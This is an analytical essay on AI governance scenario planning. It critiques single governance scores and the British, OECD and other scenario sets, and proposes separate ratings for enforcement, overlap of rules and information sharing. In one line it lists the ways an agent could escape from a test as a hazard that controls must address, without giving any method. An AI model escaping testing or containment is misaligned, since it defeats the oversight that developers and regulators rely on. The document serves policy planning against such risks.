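Whether A's rules reach a foreign developer also depends on the control. A can require good protection of model weights as a condition of sale and check it while the model is on the market. Safeguards during internal testing are much harder to impose this way, because the tests may be over before the model goes on sale, as they were in the sketch of 2030. A planner should count a control as reaching a foreign developer only if the developer must comply before the hazard begins.

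### Limits of the count

Some controls prevent far more harm than others. Planners can account for this by weighting each control, but that does not fix the problem with the mean. Suppose protecting model weights counts for 0.4, safeguards during internal testing for 0.3, incident reporting for 0.2 and release testing for 0.1. In the scattered-gap world, A then scores 0.7, B 0.8 and C 0.6, for a mean of 0.7. In the shared-gap world, every jurisdiction lacks only the internal safeguards and scores 0.7, so the mean is the same. But the common floor is 0.1 in the scattered-gap world and 0.7 in the shared-gap world.

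Enforcement is also partial. A regulator may check some developers thoroughly and others never, so a yes or no in the table is a simplification. Planners could instead enter the share of developers that comply. If 90 percent protect their weights properly in each of A and B but only 30 percent do in C, the mean is 70 percent and the lowest figure is 30. The lowest figure is the relevant one for theft, but a bad estimate for one country can determine it. The mean is less sensitive to such errors.

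The choice of jurisdictions also matters, because adding countries can lower *F* but never raise it. If planners included all twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined, the floor would be close to zero, even though none of them hosts a frontier developer. For theft of weights, it makes more sense to count only jurisdictions where developers or data centres hold weights worth stealing. For attacks with stolen weights, planners would also have to consider places where attackers could work.

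The hardest choice is what to put in *H*. If a team in the shared-gap world compiled its list of needed controls from the three existing laws, the list would include release testing, incident reporting and protection of weights, but nothing about internal tests. All three figures would then equal 1, and the team would report a perfectly governed world. A team has to start from hazards, such as the ways an agent could escape from a test, and only then turn to the laws.

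People with something to gain may try to influence that list. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns of this danger in choosing scenarios for joint safety planning. Regulated companies may want a narrow set of threats, while officials may want a broad one that extends their powers. The same pressures would apply to *H*, so planners should publish the list and the hazard each control addresses.

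### The British scenarios

The British government's AI scenarios avoid part of this problem. Both the 2023 set, published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), and the 2026 update include a separate score for global cooperation but none for regulatory strength.

Because the axes are separate, the scenario sets can include mixed cases. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms control capable but narrow systems, and the scenario scores 5 out of 5 for safety and 1 for cooperation. "Transformation Economy", from the 2026 set, scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation. A single axis that merged safety with cooperation would have put both scenarios somewhere in the middle and hidden the gap between each one's two scores.

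Leaving out regulatory strength was partly deliberate. GO-Science wrote the 2023 scenarios "policy off", without any new British measures, so that officials could add a policy to each world and see what changed. The 2026 set follows the same principle. If a scenario already contained a strict British AI law, a team could not use it to test whether Britain should pass one.

That reason does not apply to other countries' laws. A British minister has little more influence over rules made in Brussels or Beijing than over the pace of technical progress, and foreign rules affect most of the frontier models that people in Britain use. The 2026 narratives mention foreign regulation in places but don't score it, so readers cannot compare how strictly other countries regulate across scenarios.

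The missing score also weakens one of the 2023 findings. GO-Science reports, as a consistent theme of its scenarios, that challenges are harder to manage if governments' mitigations are not global. This is plausible, but no scenario in the set scores above 3 for cooperation, and the team deliberately left out largely favourable futures. The set therefore has no world of strict, coordinated regimes to compare with one of strict, uncoordinated ones. The finding is better understood as informed judgement than as a result of comparing the scenarios.

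The 2026 set includes a cooperative world, "Augmented Growth", which scores 5 for cooperation. In it, allies including the EU have agreed on shared safety standards, but countries only partly comply with the international baselines, and governments increasingly suspect that some are evading them. This is the opposite of the fragmented world, because the rules are shared but enforcement is doubtful. The Government Office for Science explains that a 5 means the top of the plausible range for 2030, not perfection, but someone who saw only the score could still assume that countries were keeping to the standards.

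The cooperation axis could also overstate how much countries cooperate on AI in a fragmented world. The Government Office for Science divides global cooperation into international cooperation, global conflict and globalised supply chains. A peaceful world with a steady trade in chips and no shared AI safety rules might score 5 for the absence of conflict, 5 for supply chains and 1 for cooperation on AI governance. The office does not say that it averages these parts, but their average would be 3.7, which is higher than the cooperation score of four of the five scenarios in the 2026 set.

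Other scenario sets leave out the fragmented world, in which countries have strict national rules but don't coordinate them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts five futures by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. Regulation appears in these futures mainly as a response to events. In one ending, after a wave of automated hacking, the United States, the EU and China hastily pass harmonised laws against publishing models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a coordinated worldwide halt, an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI.

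### The OECD's matrix

A scenario exercise by the OECD comes closer to using a single governance score. Its Global Strategy Group met informally on 15 and 16 October 2024 to discuss the future of AI governance (OECD, 2024). Representatives of member states, other countries, business and trade unions spent a day and a half working through a set of scenarios. Scenarios from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input (OECD, 2025). The experts had identified more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy imperatives in their first year, so the material had to be simplified a great deal before the meeting.

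The OECD used a two-by-two matrix whose dimensions are how much priority the global governance system gives to "safety and responsibility" and to "inclusion and access". The system achieves both in the ideal scenario, favours one at the expense of the other in two suboptimal scenarios, and achieves neither in the worst.

A single governance-strength score treats global governance as one system with one set of priorities. A fragmented world instead has separate governments, each of which may care a great deal about safety within its own borders. A participant placing that world would probably notice the strict laws and rate it highly on safety and responsibility. If AI services were also cheap and widely available, the world would end up in the ideal corner, even though nobody was supervising what passed between the blocs.

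The simplification suited the meeting better than it would suit a risk assessment. Delegates were there to discuss what global governance should aim for and what role the OECD should play, and imagining the system as a whole helps with that. The OECD also says that the matrix guided the scenarios without limiting them. The discussion themes for every scenario included how to manage changing global power dynamics, so delegates could raise divisions between blocs. The simplification is more dangerous if other planners copy the matrix without the discussion.

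OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sorts futures only by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It does not rate governance, so it cannot misclassify a fragmented world, but anyone who wants to test a regulation against these futures has to add the state of governance themselves.

### Whether more axes make the exercise unwieldy

Practitioners can reasonably object that separate measures of governance would make scenario exercises too complicated. The five two-ended axes of the first British exercise already gave 32 combinations. If the team replaced its present cooperation axis with three governance axes, it would have eight axes and 256 combinations. Officials who receive a long table of scores may also stop reading the stories.

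For the 2026 update, the UK Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption, because the old axis confused how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. This doubled the number of possible combinations of axis endpoints but added no scenarios, which suggests that more axes need not mean more scenarios. The same argument would justify separate axes for how strictly governments enforce AI rules and how well they work together.

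Many combinations also describe nearly the same world. Suppose planners rate enforcement, overlap of rules and information sharing as high or low, which gives eight combinations. If enforcement is low everywhere, it matters much less whether countries' laws are similar or whether regulators share the few reports they receive. Planners could treat the four combinations with low enforcement as one world of weak regulation, which leaves five worlds to consider. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, similarly cautions that the dimensions of AI governance are not independent and that some arrangements are more likely than others.

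Users can simplify in other ways. The Government Office for Science reports that Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios by assuming highly capable AI and using only three of the five futures. The department also redefined the remaining uncertainties for its own field, so that global cooperation, for example, included whether Britain builds or buys its AI. A team concerned with frontier risks could do the same and spend the time saved on governance.

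Planners can use the new measures to rate scenarios they have already written, without turning the measures into axes for generating new ones. Rating five scenarios for enforcement, overlap and information sharing takes 15 judgements. If none combines strong enforcement with little sharing, the team can rewrite one so that it does.

Some exercises do not need even this. A half-day workshop on AI in schools deals mostly with harms that stay within one country, and the organisers would do better to spend the time on teachers and pupils.

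### Separate ratings and what to observe

Separate ratings make sense only if enforcement at home and coordination abroad can vary independently. The two often require different tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that what a domestic regulator needs from controls on AI chips "differs substantially" from what a treaty verifier needs. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing models after training, once for domestic regulation and once for agreements between states. The two ratings differ for 14 of the 20. Seven mechanisms are primary tools at home and five are primary tools between states, but only one is both. These ratings are expert judgements about feasibility, not measurements of regimes in operation, but they make it likely that a state could become very good at domestic enforcement without gaining much that would help it verify an agreement.

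Schiff also separates these matters, with one dimension for how centralised governance is and another for how robust monitoring and enforcement are. But centralisation differs from coordination between states. The EU is Schiff's example of a centralised approach, because one law applies in all its member states. China could be just as centralised, and the two might still share nothing.

Three ratings would cover the differences that matter most here. Each could run from 1 to 5, like the British axes.

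| Rating | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | What to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** | Authorities rarely check whether developers comply | Authorities check the needed controls and correct breaches | Share of needed controls that an authority checked in the past year; staff able to test a model; corrections that developers carried out |
| **Overlap of rules** | Hardly any needed control applies everywhere | All relevant jurisdictions enforce the needed controls | *F* and *U* for cross-border hazards; tests that one regulator accepts from another |
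| **Information sharing** | Each authority keeps its reports and test results | Affected states receive warnings quickly | Days between a report and a warning to affected states; share of known incidents that an authority first learned of from the press; joint exercises |

To assess enforcement, planners should look at what authorities do before and after a model's release. Schiff lists several activities that leave evidence, including pre-deployment testing, independent audits, monitoring of products on the market, and channels for whistleblowers and incident reports. Fines alone would be a misleading measure for a regime like China's, which acts largely before products launch. The number of inspections can also mislead if every inspector reads the same documents from the developer. A better indicator is the share of a developer's safety claims that someone independent has checked.

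The rating for overlap should cover only controls on hazards that cross borders, so that countries do not score lower for useful diversity in their other rules. Planners should also record *F* and *U* separately, because governments can raise *F* by copying one another's laws but need new rules to raise *U*.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that global coordination with shared threat models, uniform standards and binding enforcement is unrealistic under current conditions, but that partial coordination among willing participants still helps because it makes them less uncertain about how others will respond. A five-point rating can record such progress, whereas a choice between "coordinated" and "fragmented" would miss anything short of a global agreement.

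Information sharing needs its own rating because states can exchange warnings while keeping different laws. The most useful indicator is probably the number of days between the first report of an incident to any authority and the day the affected country's authority heard about it. Planners could count this for each known incident that crossed a border. A signed agreement or a telephone line should earn little credit until the parties have used it or at least tested it in an exercise. By that standard, the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would hardly have raised the rating by early December.

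With these ratings, the fragmented world might score 5 for enforcement, 2 for overlap and 1 for information sharing. The health ministry's planners would see that their hospital plan depends mainly on information sharing, which has the lowest score. They should not average the three scores, because that would give them a single score again, 2.7.

Some of the evidence will be hard to obtain. Governments may keep security contacts secret, so outsiders could rate information sharing too low, and undiscovered incidents will not appear in any count of days. Planners can give a range where they are unsure. If they rated information sharing "1 to 3", the ministry would know to test its hospital plan twice, once with foreign warnings and once without.
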